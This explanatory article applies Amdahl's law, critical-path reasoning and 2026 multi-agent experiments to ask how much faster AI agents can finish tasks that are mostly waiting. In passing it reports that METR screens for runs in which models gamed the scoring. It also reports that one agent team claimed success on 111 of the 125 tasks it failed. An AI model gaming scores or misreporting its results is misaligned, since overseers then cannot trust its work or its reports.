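# How far faster and parallel AI agents can shorten tasks that consist mostly of waiting

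## Why can a task with little work in it take months?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. They can write and run code, look things up, fill in forms and send messages. They often work faster than people, and a company can run many copies at once. Projects may not speed up as much as the work does, because in many projects the work takes up only a small part of the time. The rest is spent waiting for an experiment to run, a model to train, a shipment to arrive or an official to sign.

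Elapsed time is the calendar time from a task's start to its end. Labor time is the total time people or agents spend actively working on it. Waiting time is the part of elapsed time when the task cannot continue until something outside the worker's control happens. Labor and waiting can add up to more than the elapsed time, because ten people who work side by side for an hour put in ten hours of labor. They can also add up to less, because a lone worker sleeps and has other jobs, so a task can sit idle for days even when nothing is blocking it.

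Suppose a fitter installing a new kitchen spends a day measuring the room and ordering cabinets, which arrive six weeks later. Fitting them takes three days. A stonemason can measure for the worktop only after that, because the stone must match the cabinets as installed, and the workshop needs two weeks to cut it. Laying the stone and connecting the sink takes one more day. These numbers are illustrative but ordinary. They add up to about five working days of labor and eight weeks of waiting, so a fitter who worked infinitely fast would finish only one week earlier.

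The proportions of work and waiting vary more in research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of AI systems, describes how long one measurement takes. The staff first set up access to the new model and try it on a few practice tasks. They then launch about 1,000 test runs, six on each task. The runs are independent, so in theory they can all finish within a day. In practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and the staff have to restart runs. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, several people review the suspicious ones, and the staff analyze the corrected scores. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR does not split that time into labor and waiting, but a model that finished every run instantly would save only the day that the runs should take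 and some of the time lost to restarts.

A large speedup in labor can shorten a task only slightly if most of the task is waiting. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave participants eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster, and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. If the job had also included a two-day wait for a computing cluster, the total time would have fallen from 56 hours to about 52.4, a speedup of 1.07x.

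### Four causes of waiting

Some waits come from physics or biology. Builders usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after they pour it. Common gut bacteria grow into visible colonies overnight, but the bacterium that causes tuberculosis may need several weeks. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks. Hurrying such a process often spoils it, and if a faster method is possible, someone has to find it first.

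Some tasks also have to wait for a computation to finish. The automatic tests of a large program take minutes or hours, a small machine-learning experiment takes hours or days, and the training run of a leading AI model can take months. More or better hardware shortens many of these computations.

When a task has to wait for people to review or decide something, their work usually takes little of that time. A planning authority in England normally has eight weeks by law to decide on a small building application and thirteen on a major one. The officer may need only a few hours for the file. The rest of the time, it sits in a queue or waits until the committee meets or the neighbors can no longer object. Scientific journals commonly take months to decide on a manuscript that each referee reads in a day.

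Transport and supply account for much of the rest. A container ship takes a month or more from Shanghai to Rotterdam. Goods made to order can take far longer. In recent years, buyers of large power transformers have waited two years or more, much of that time for a place in the factory's schedule.

While one party waits, another is often working. The household waits six weeks for its cabinets while a joiner builds them or, more likely, builds somebody else's. An agent that works only for the household doesn't shorten that wait, but agents that took over the joiner's paperwork and scheduling might. They couldn't shorten the wait for concrete to cure in this way, because nobody is doing work that they could take over.

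### Serial dependency

Waits would matter much less if they could all run at the same time. If the household could order the stone on the first day, the two weeks of cutting would happen during the six-week wait for cabinets. It cannot, because the second step needs the result of the first, a relation called a serial dependency. The longest chain of dependent steps in a project, its critical path, sets the shortest possible elapsed time. Speeding up work off that path saves no time. An electrician who rewires the lights during the six weeks can take one day or ten without changing the date the kitchen is ready.

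A project can also be late because it has too few workers. The delay can look much the same from outside, but in this case adding workers helps. METR makes this distinction when it defines a long task. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or agents could split them up. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

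Debugging is serial but consists largely of labor, so a faster worker shortens it even if a second worker does not. The critical path in the kitchen consists mostly of waits, so neither faster workers nor more of them would shorten it much. A rough test for any late project is to imagine twice as many equally good workers on it. If the end date would be much earlier, the project was short of workers.

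### What an agent changes

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to METR. Much of the difference comes from taking fewer actions. An agent can often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error, and it has less to look up. Running more copies of an agent can make up for a shortage of workers. Agents can also work around the clock. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counts a month of human work as 167 hours. A week has 168 hours, so an agent working nonstop at human speed would do a month's work in a week.

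That calculation holds only for work with no waits in it. An agent that orders the cabinets at three in the morning saves a night, but the six-week wait remains. Round-the-clock work does help by closing the gaps that people leave between steps, as when a result arrives on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday. These gaps add up in a project with many rounds, where a round is one cycle of choosing an experiment, running it and learning the result. With an average gap of half a day, twenty rounds take ten extra days. The gaps hardly matter in a project with a single wait of six months.

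### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes in units of time, and it is easy to mistake it for a forecast of elapsed time. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which an agent has an even chance of success. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that range from one second to 30 hours. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts distort less. They then gave the tasks to AI agents, about eight attempts each, and fitted a curve of this form for every agent:

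p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the agent would succeed at a 24-hour task one time in three, and would reach 80% only on tasks of three hours or less.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and in a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) described a sixfold rise in the nine months after the paper. In a March analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first at 12 hours, though the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made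 public. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

METR had too few long tasks. When it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on November 20, also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original collection. The 12-hour figure from March was therefore measured on an older set of tasks.

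These numbers include little waiting, if any. Kwa and colleagues recorded the duration of each human attempt, which includes a good deal besides productive work. In recordings of 50 attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The definition of the horizon does not separate time spent thinking from time spent watching a program run. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks within the collection, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. METR rates each of these tasks at eight hours, which is the time limit rather than a completion time. Waiting for a program to run either counted as labor and had to fit inside that limit, or did not count because the clock was stopped. In both cases, a three-week training run cannot show up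 in the horizon.

METR's tasks exclude other kinds of waiting by design. METR wants tasks that are self-contained and that a computer can score, so none requires cooperation with other people or agents, such as waiting for a reviewer or a delivery, and the surroundings seldom change unless the agent acts on them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features of real work, such as real-time coordination or a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR pointed out in January that most human tasks that last for months involve collaboration. It saw no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean for a project in which a manager normally gives feedback.

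The labor measured by a horizon may also differ from the labor a given company would save. On a handful of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it; one repair took 81 minutes instead of five. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. These are too few cases to show that the ratio holds generally, but if it did, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of an experienced insider's time.

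METR's January note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It adds that converting this into a research speedup would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing the rest by hand. Estimating elapsed time would also require measuring the waits on the critical path. For example, rewriting a program whose tests run in seconds and renovating the kitchen might each take 40 hours of labor. An agent with a 40-hour horizon that worked five times as fast as a person could finish the program in eight hours, when it succeeded. Even with a robot body, the same agent would still wait eight weeks for the kitchen's cabinets and stone.

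## What is the largest speedup that agents can give?

The steps that agents cannot speed up limit the speedup of the whole task. Computer designers encountered the same limit in the 1960s, when they were debating whether to build faster processors or connect many processors together.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued for using a single fast processor. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", such as moving and organizing data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought that a specialized machine might halve it but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. He concluded that parallel processing could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast.

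His article has no equations, but the figures are easy to reconstruct. If housekeeping shrinks from 40% of the old running time to 20% and everything else becomes instantaneous, the job takes 20% of the old time, a speedup of 5x. If housekeeping instead shrinks to a third of its old length, the job takes about 13% of the old time, a speedup of 7.5x.

The same reasoning works for any task. Let the old elapsed time be 1, let p be the share of it that gets faster, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. The part then takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the formula now known as Amdahl's law:

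speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero, so the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) and never exceeds it.

| Share of elapsed time that gets faster (p) | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14x | 1.29x | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 1.98x | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

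How much the same improvement in agents helps depends on the task. Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster barely shortens the task in the top row, but it shortens the task in the bottom row by a further factor of more than five.

The share p refers to elapsed time before the speedup, not to cost or hours on a timesheet. It is easy to overestimate s. If agents do half of the labor 50 times faster and don't speed up the other half, the labor as a whole takes 51% of the time it used to. The overall speedup is therefore 1.96x, although the average of 50 and 1 is 25.5. People who are asked how much faster they work may think first of the tasks that sped up most.

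### A 40-day project

In a hypothetical project, a small team tests a new coating for a machine part. The labor of designing the test, preparing the samples and analyzing the results takes 10 days. The experiment runs for 12 days, shipping takes 10, and a safety office needs 8 to approve the result. The steps happen in sequence, so the project lasts 40 days and p is 25%.

If agents did the labor ten times faster, it would take one day and the whole project 31, a speedup of 1.29x. If the labor took no time, the project would still take 30 days, a speedup of 1.33x. The first tenfold improvement saves nine days, and further increases in the agents' speed can save at most one more. After the tenfold improvement, getting the safety office to answer two days earlier would save more time than making the agents infinitely fast. Halving the original project to 20 days would require cutting at least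 10 days of waiting. Amdahl similarly concluded that effort spent on parallel processing in computers is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

This arithmetic assumes that the project goes through the same waits as before. If an agent designs the experiment badly and the team has to repeat it, the project takes 43 days instead of 31, which is longer than it took without agents. In software, evnm's *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* points out that language models write both code and bugs quickly, so a feature may need more rounds of review and testing. But an agent whose careful design prevents a repeat that people would have needed saves 12 days, more than instant labor would.

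### Total work and the critical path

Amdahl's formula treats a task as a single sequence, but most projects have branches. For these, computer scientists use the total work, which is the time a single worker would need for all the labor, and the length of the critical path. *Cilk*, a 1995 paper by Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues on a system for running programs on many processors, uses them to give two lower limits on a program's running time. With P processors, a program takes at least the total work divided by P, because P processors do at most P hours of work per hour. It also takes at least as long as the critical path, however many processors there are.

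The same limits hold for projects if waits count toward the critical path but not toward the total work, since nobody has to attend to them:

elapsed time ≥ the larger of (critical path) and (total work / number of workers)

A schedule cannot always reach this minimum, but a good one gets close. Blumofe and colleagues achieved running times very near the sum of the two quantities, and that sum is at most twice the larger one.

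METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems has a total work of 1,000 hours and a critical path of one hour. Ten agents working at human speed need at least 100 hours, a thousand agents need one hour, and any additional agents would have nothing to do. The coating project, by contrast, has a total work of 10 days and a critical path of 40 days. The critical path sets the minimum time even with one worker, so adding a second doesn't lower it.

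Extra workers can shorten the critical path if a labor step on it divides into independent pieces. Suppose six of the ten labor days are spent checking 600 old test records, which the team can divide up. The other four are spent on design and interpretation, where each step depends on the one before. Six agents working at human speed would check the records in one day and finish the project in 35 days. A single agent ten times as fast as a person would shorten all of the labor and finish in 31 days. Six of these fast agents would finish in 30.5 days.

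*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Snapchat that finds the independent steps in an agent's plan and runs them at the same time. The plan then takes about as long as its critical path rather than the sum of all its steps. Agents that work together also lose time to coordination, and only controlled tests can show how much.

In a project with parallel branches, speeding up one branch can also make another the critical path. Suppose a programmer needs 20 days to write the control software for a device while the device spends 15 days in transit. The critical path consists entirely of labor, so Amdahl's formula, applied to that path alone, gives no upper limit on the speedup. But if an agent writes the software in two days, the shipment becomes the critical path and the project takes 15 days, a speedup of 1.33x.

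### Doing more in the same time

Two decades after Amdahl's article, a group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States measured speedups that seemed to break his law. They ran three programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs' serial parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time, for which Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110x to 200x. Gustafson (1988) reported speedups of 1,016x to 1,021x in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*.

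The group had made the problems bigger. Given a more powerful machine, Gustafson argued, people rarely run the same problem in less time. They use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and so the running time stays about the same. The serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow with the problem, while the parallel part grows with the number of processors. If s′ and p′ are the serial and parallel shares of the time on the parallel machine, and N is the number of processors, then:

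scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

This speedup is relative to the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. The formula is consistent with Amdahl's because the serial part is a far smaller share of that larger job.

In the coating project, agents ten times as fast could do 100 days of labor in the original ten. People would have needed 130 days for the enlarged project, so the scaled speedup is 3.25x. The team might prepare many more samples for the same experiment and analyze the results more thoroughly. This is a gain if the team wants more results and if the laboratory, carrier and safety office can handle the larger batch in the same time. A customer who needs to know whether one coating works still gets the answer on day 40.

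Spare capacity can also go into other projects. Someone working on the coating has nothing to do for 30 of the 40 days, so in principle one person could run four such projects at once and finish one every ten days. An agent ten times as fast could finish one every day. With enough laboratory space, testing 30 coatings would take the person about 330 days and the agent about 60, a speedup of 5.5x, although each project would still take at least 31 days. This works only if the projects are independent. If each coating builds on the results of the last, the agent needs 31 days per coating.

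### Replacing the slow part

Another objection to Amdahl's law is that the amount of slow work in a project may not be fixed. Engineers who can run simulations cheaply may need fewer physical tests. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if a job needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it rises as they become easier to substitute for each other.

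Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied a standard formula of this kind to AI researchers, who divide their time between coding and everything else. If coding used to take a share p of their time and becomes s times faster, their output per day rises by this factor:

speedup = (p × s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. If coding took half the total time, the ceiling is 2x when σ is 0 and 4x when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, the formula becomes s^p, which has no ceiling but grows slowly, so coding a hundred times faster gives a 10x overall speedup.

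Some evidence counts against the strictest version. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the output of both, since researchers would have had at most twice as much time for everything else. Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and that researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it, which Kwa finds hard to believe. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

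The argument depends on the new code being about as useful as the old. Kwa gives several reasons to doubt this, including that AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. People also ask agents for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Such code could multiply eightfold while other work limited research as much as before. Coding and the rest of a researcher's job are also both labor, so the case has little bearing on whether labor can replace waiting. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, makes a similar assumption about labor and computing power, and critics dispute how far one can replace the other.

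Analysis can shorten some waits but not others. If simulations let the coating team cut the experiment from 12 days to 6, fast agents would finish the project in 25 days, less than the apparent minimum of 30. But analysis can't replace the delivery or the safety office's signature, so even if simulation made the experiment unnecessary and the labor took no time, the project would still take 18 days, a speedup of 2.2x.

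### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to a different slow part, the judgment of the person who directs the agents. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. For a share ν of them, the agent cannot guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and divides the task into pieces. If each of these also takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, the total human effort H is:

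H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three constants stand for checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents reduce the human effort a task takes, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much. In Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units. Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not test whether effort is proportional to task size, because they assume it.

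Agents could give a very large speedup even if human effort grows in proportion to the task. If people's judgment took 1% of the original time and agents did the rest instantly, the speedup would be 100x. The limit depends on the human share, which Liang has not measured. As an illustration, Liang supposes that 90% of scientific labor is routine and 10% is serial insight, which gives a ceiling of 10x. Liang matches this to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. The match is loose, because with a 10x ceiling a century of progress takes at least ten years, and reaching ten requires the routine work to take no time. If routine work became only ten times faster, which Liang calls plausible, the speedup would be 5.3x and the century of progress would take 19 years.

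Adding people to supply more judgment helps less than one might expect. In Liang's model of a team, people divide the work, but the time lost to coordination grows with the number of people and with how much each produces for the others to integrate. With the values Liang chose, which are also invented, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units, a speedup of 1.8x. If faster agents did not add to the time spent on integration, the speedup would be 3.2x.

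Liang gives three reasons the model could fail. A single instruction may settle many decisions at once, automatic tests can take over the checking, and agents may learn what a person wants during a task. Liang considers the third the most likely cause of failure. If this learning steadily reduced the share of novel decisions, the effort of specifying them would grow only with the logarithm of the task's size.

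Liang also expected agents to be mediocre at extending the frontier of knowledge, except possibly in fields such as mathematics, where a machine can check the result. That exception has turned out to be large. In November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, ranks it as the field's most important result of the year so far. The case for a human bottleneck is stronger in fields where only people can judge the quality of the work.

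The model counts the effort of judging but not the delay before it, such as the time a file spends in a queue. It also leaves out physical waits, such as laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which come on top of the human effort. Liang argues that if each insight depends on the one before, extra copies of an agent don't help, but a system that thought a hundred times faster than a person could get through a year of such insights in less than four days.

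### Inherently serial computations

Some computations may also be impossible to split among computers, in which case adding more would not shorten the wait. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explains this with sudoku puzzles. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the stack.

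Their formal definition separates the number of operations that happen side by side (width) from the number that happen in a row (depth). A problem of size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it with width that grows no faster than some power of N and depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of N. Otherwise it is inherently serial. For an input of a million items, the square of the logarithm (to base 2) is about 400, so a parallel problem might take hundreds of steps in a row where a serial one takes a million.

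Liu and colleagues propose that many practical problems are inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many colliding objects, making a sequence of decisions and answering mathematical questions. They cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter chains of the same total length. This suggests that several agents thinking briefly cannot always replace one that thinks for longer, though a majority vote is one of the simplest ways to combine their answers.

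The hypothesis rests on the unproved assumption that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps are inherently serial. Most theorists believe this. The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not settle the matter, since according to Computational Complexity it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes of problems. Chains of steps that look unavoidable also call for caution, because they may come from the method rather than the problem. The usual way to compute a determinant, a number that summarizes a square table of numbers, clears one column after another, and each step needs the result of the last. Yet the post mentions that a circuit can compute it with a depth that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the table's size.

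Liu and colleagues add that their claim concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Most practical cases may still divide well, and a parallel method may give an approximate answer that is good enough. A serial computation can also be fast, because a modern processor performs billions of operations per second. The wait becomes long when there are many steps or each step is large, as in training an AI model, where every update starts from the result of the previous one. Faster chips shorten every step, while additional chips shorten a step only as far as it can be divided.

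## How much time do parallel agents save in controlled tests?

In 2026 several research groups measured how close teams of agents come to these limits. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team working in parallel, then compared how long each took or how far each got in a fixed time. All the tasks ran on computers, and none lasted longer than three days.

### Divisible and serial tasks

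In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law by giving teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs, which together produced a mathematics library, an analysis of simulated data or a drawing. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 jobs were independent. In a mixed version, 10 jobs formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the jobs to agents in advance, ran each combination five times and measured the elapsed time.

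If every job takes equally long, Amdahl's law limits the speedup on the most divisible version to 1.8x for two agents and 3.6x for five. The teams typically achieved 2.19x. The shortfall came mainly from agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did not fall significantly below the limit. On the most serial version, where the limit for five agents was 1.2x, the average speedup was 1.13x.

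Office work on a computer shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a mouse and keyboard on 233 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a phone across several online shops. A planning agent split each task among up to five workers, each with its own virtual desktop. The researchers measured the "parallelism degree", which is the number of steps all workers took divided by the number on the critical path. It was about 2.2 for tasks with independent parts, 2.3 for tasks in which some parts depended on others but separate branches could run together, and 1.09 for serial tasks. So even on divisible tasks, up to five workers together completed only about two steps at a time on average.

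The parallelism degree doesn't measure speedup over a single agent, because a single agent might not take all those steps. Working alone, the workers' model averaged 36.7 steps per task, slightly fewer than the 38.7 on the team's critical path. But it completed only 28% of the tasks, compared with the team's 46%, and often stopped early with a wrong answer. On tasks that both completed, the team's critical path was 1.36 times shorter for shopping but longer for web searches.

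A fairer comparison keeps the planner and changes only the number of workers. On a sample of 51 tasks, the critical path fell from 60.5 steps with one worker to 39.0 with three and 33.3 with five, while the success rate barely changed. Measured in steps, five workers were 1.8 times as fast as one. Yu and colleagues did not count the planner's work between rounds, so the speedup in minutes could differ.

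### Time lost to coordination

A team has to do some work that a lone agent avoids. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, observe that parallel systems often run slower than a single agent, and they give a rule for when to split a group of independent steps:

time for all steps in a row > time for the slowest step + rediscovery + reconciliation

Rediscovery is the time workers spend finding information the planner already had, and reconciliation is the time it takes to make their results fit together. Lin and colleagues built a system that gives every worker a copy of the planner's conversation and writes down shared conventions before the work starts. It splits the work only if the expected saving is large enough. Language models were bad at predicting how long they would take because they tend to answer in human working time, so the system has them estimate how much text they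 will write. On nine tasks, it was on average 2.6x as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Both losses appear in an experiment on repairing Python programs in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026). The programs consisted of modules with five bugs each, and all the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A lone agent repairing the largest programs took about 29 seconds per module. A worker repairing only one module took a median of 97 seconds, because it had to read the instructions and the program from scratch and run its own tests.

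Agents had more trouble reconciling their edits in a set of smaller programs. In one, either of two modules could apply a customer's discount, and two agents each added it to their own module. Each edit worked on its own, but together they applied the discount twice. Both agents then noticed the fault and removed their own discount, so none remained. Such conflicts arose in 11 of 28 runs, and teams that simply merged all their edits failed in all 11. Teams that tested the edits separately before combining them always succeeded, but with Haiku they took about 250 seconds on average, while a lone agent took 85 seconds and also always succeeded.

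When Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own jobs instead of assigning them, the median speedup across all versions fell from 1.36x to 0.88x, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the ones they depended on were finished. They also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. Fixed assignments have the smaller drawback that no other agent can take over a slow agent's job. With fixed assignments, the average agent waited 2.6 seconds per round for the slowest one, compared with 1.4 seconds in the teams that organized themselves.

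The slowest worker added far more time in the program repairs, where it took between 1.45 and 3.5 times as long as the median worker. On the largest programs, a team that merged each repair as soon as it was ready would have fixed 90% of the faults 4.6x faster than a lone agent, but all of them only 3.6x faster.

### Slow checks

Li and colleagues also calculated how long the work would take if testing the combined program took time. They recorded how long each agent worked and assumed that all workers started together and never queued for a computer. The completion times below are therefore modeled, and each is an average over three programs.

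| Modules | One agent, instant checks | Team, instant checks | Speedup, instant checks | Speedup, 1-minute checks | Speedup, 5-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 min | 3.5 min | 0.68x | 0.67x | 0.67x |
| 8 | 4.2 min | 2.9 min | 1.43x | 1.04x | 0.79x |
| 16 | 9.2 min | 4.5 min | 2.05x | 1.43x | 0.91x |
| 32 | 15.3 min | 4.1 min | 3.69x | 2.42x | 1.32x |

The single agent's time grows with the number of modules, while the team's depends mostly on its slowest worker. The team is therefore faster only above a certain number of modules, which is between four and eight if checks are instant and above 16 if each check takes five minutes.

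Slow checks reduce the team's speed advantage, because extra workers cannot shorten them and the team usually waits for more of them. The lone agent waits for one check at the start and one at the end, while the team usually waits for three because it tests the repairs separately and then together. With five-minute checks, the 32-module program takes about 25 minutes with one agent and 19 with a team. With hour-long checks, it would take about two and a quarter hours with one agent and three with a team. Skipping the separate tests would avoid the team's extra wait. This would have been safe on these programs, which produced no conflicts, but it failed on the smaller ones.

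Slow tests during the repair work can have the opposite effect. The lone agent usually ran every test each time, 289 in the largest programs, whereas a worker ran only the 9 to 18 that involved its own module. If each test took a second longer, the team's speedup with instant final checks would rise to 7.4x, because the workers would wait for different tests at the same time. If starting the tests took an extra minute regardless of how many there were, the speedup would fall to 2.3x. Parallel agents can shorten a wait if it consists of many separate pieces.

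### Trading agents for hours

Research has no fixed list of jobs to finish, so its speed can be measured by how soon a team reaches a given quality. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's research agents for 72 hours on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning models. Each agent had its own graphics processor (GPU) and took an earlier solution from a shared pool, tried to improve it or combine it with another, and returned the result without waiting for the other agents. The researchers measured the average percentile the solutions would have reached among the human competitors.

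For one, two, four and eight agents, this formula fits the scores closely:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

P is the percentile, t the number of hours and N the number of agents, and the logarithms are to base 10. More agents and more hours both raise g, with diminishing returns. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, more agents can make up for fewer hours, and vice versa. After 72 hours, one agent should reach the 63rd percentile, close to the 63.5 measured. Eight agents should get there in about 4.3 hours, a speedup of 17x. Eight agents should need about 42 minutes to reach the lower score that one agent reaches in three hours, a speedup of 4.3x.

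Part of the eight agents' 17x speedup over one agent must come from a better search, because a lone agent that took all eight agents' turns in order would need only eight times as long as the team. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that several agents try more varied solutions and are less likely to get stuck. The 17x figure is imprecise. Scores rise slowly after the first hours, so raising or lowering the target by one standard error, about four points, would put the eight agents' time anywhere between 3 and 7.5 hours. The measured scores do support a large speedup, since eight agents averaged 59.9 after three hours and one agent averaged 56.8 after 24.

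The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, C, between more agents and longer runs. The best number of agents is √(2.631C/4.854), or about 0.74√C. With 72 GPU-hours, six agents working for 12 hours should reach the 68th percentile, five points higher than one agent working for 72 hours. If the GPU-hours double, the number of agents and the length of the run should each rise by about 40%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues limit this advice to their own system. The split maximizes the score for a given number of GPU-hours, so someone in a hurry would use more agents.

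Extending the formula to hundreds of agents would be a mistake. Its designers chose a form in which the score approaches 100 as agents are added, however short the time, so it doesn't account for steps that must run one after another. It implies that about 270 agents could match the lone agent's 72-hour score in one hour, even though the system allows a single program to run for up to nine hours.

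The gain also depended on the agents sharing solutions. Eight agents that worked without seeing any earlier solutions scored 64.0 after 24 hours and only 65.2 after 72. They reached the lone agent's final score sooner but barely exceeded it.

A simple formula in Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, explains why independent attempts run out of steam. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score about

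μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the gain over a single attempt by only about 41%. Wang and colleagues tested up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs and faster GPU programs, with 12 hours for each. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did. When 100 agents worked in ten teams of ten, each sharing notes on a forum, the best team beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks. But a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried large teams, perhaps because members copied each other and settled on one solution. Putting a manager in charge of teams of ten also lowered their scores, because the workers had to wait for the manager.

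These results compare scores after a fixed time, so most don't show how much time a team saves. The exception is a machine-learning task on which two agents working together for six hours beat one working for 12, taking half the time for the same number of agent-hours. The lone agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 in its second six hours, while adding a teammate raised the score by more than five points.

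### From hours to months

Coordination losses could be proportionally smaller in a long project. A worker that spends a minute reading instructions loses most of its advantage on a two-minute repair but almost none on a week's work. Many of the agents in these tests also ran on small or older models, and better models may avoid some of the conflicts.

Long projects have other problems, though. Mieczkowski and colleagues and Li and colleagues specified in advance which parts depended on which, but a project team often finds out only when something breaks. Mistakes also have more time to spread. The agent team tested by Yu and colleagues reported success on 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. In a project lasting months, other agents might build on such a result for weeks before anyone noticed, and would then have to redo that work.

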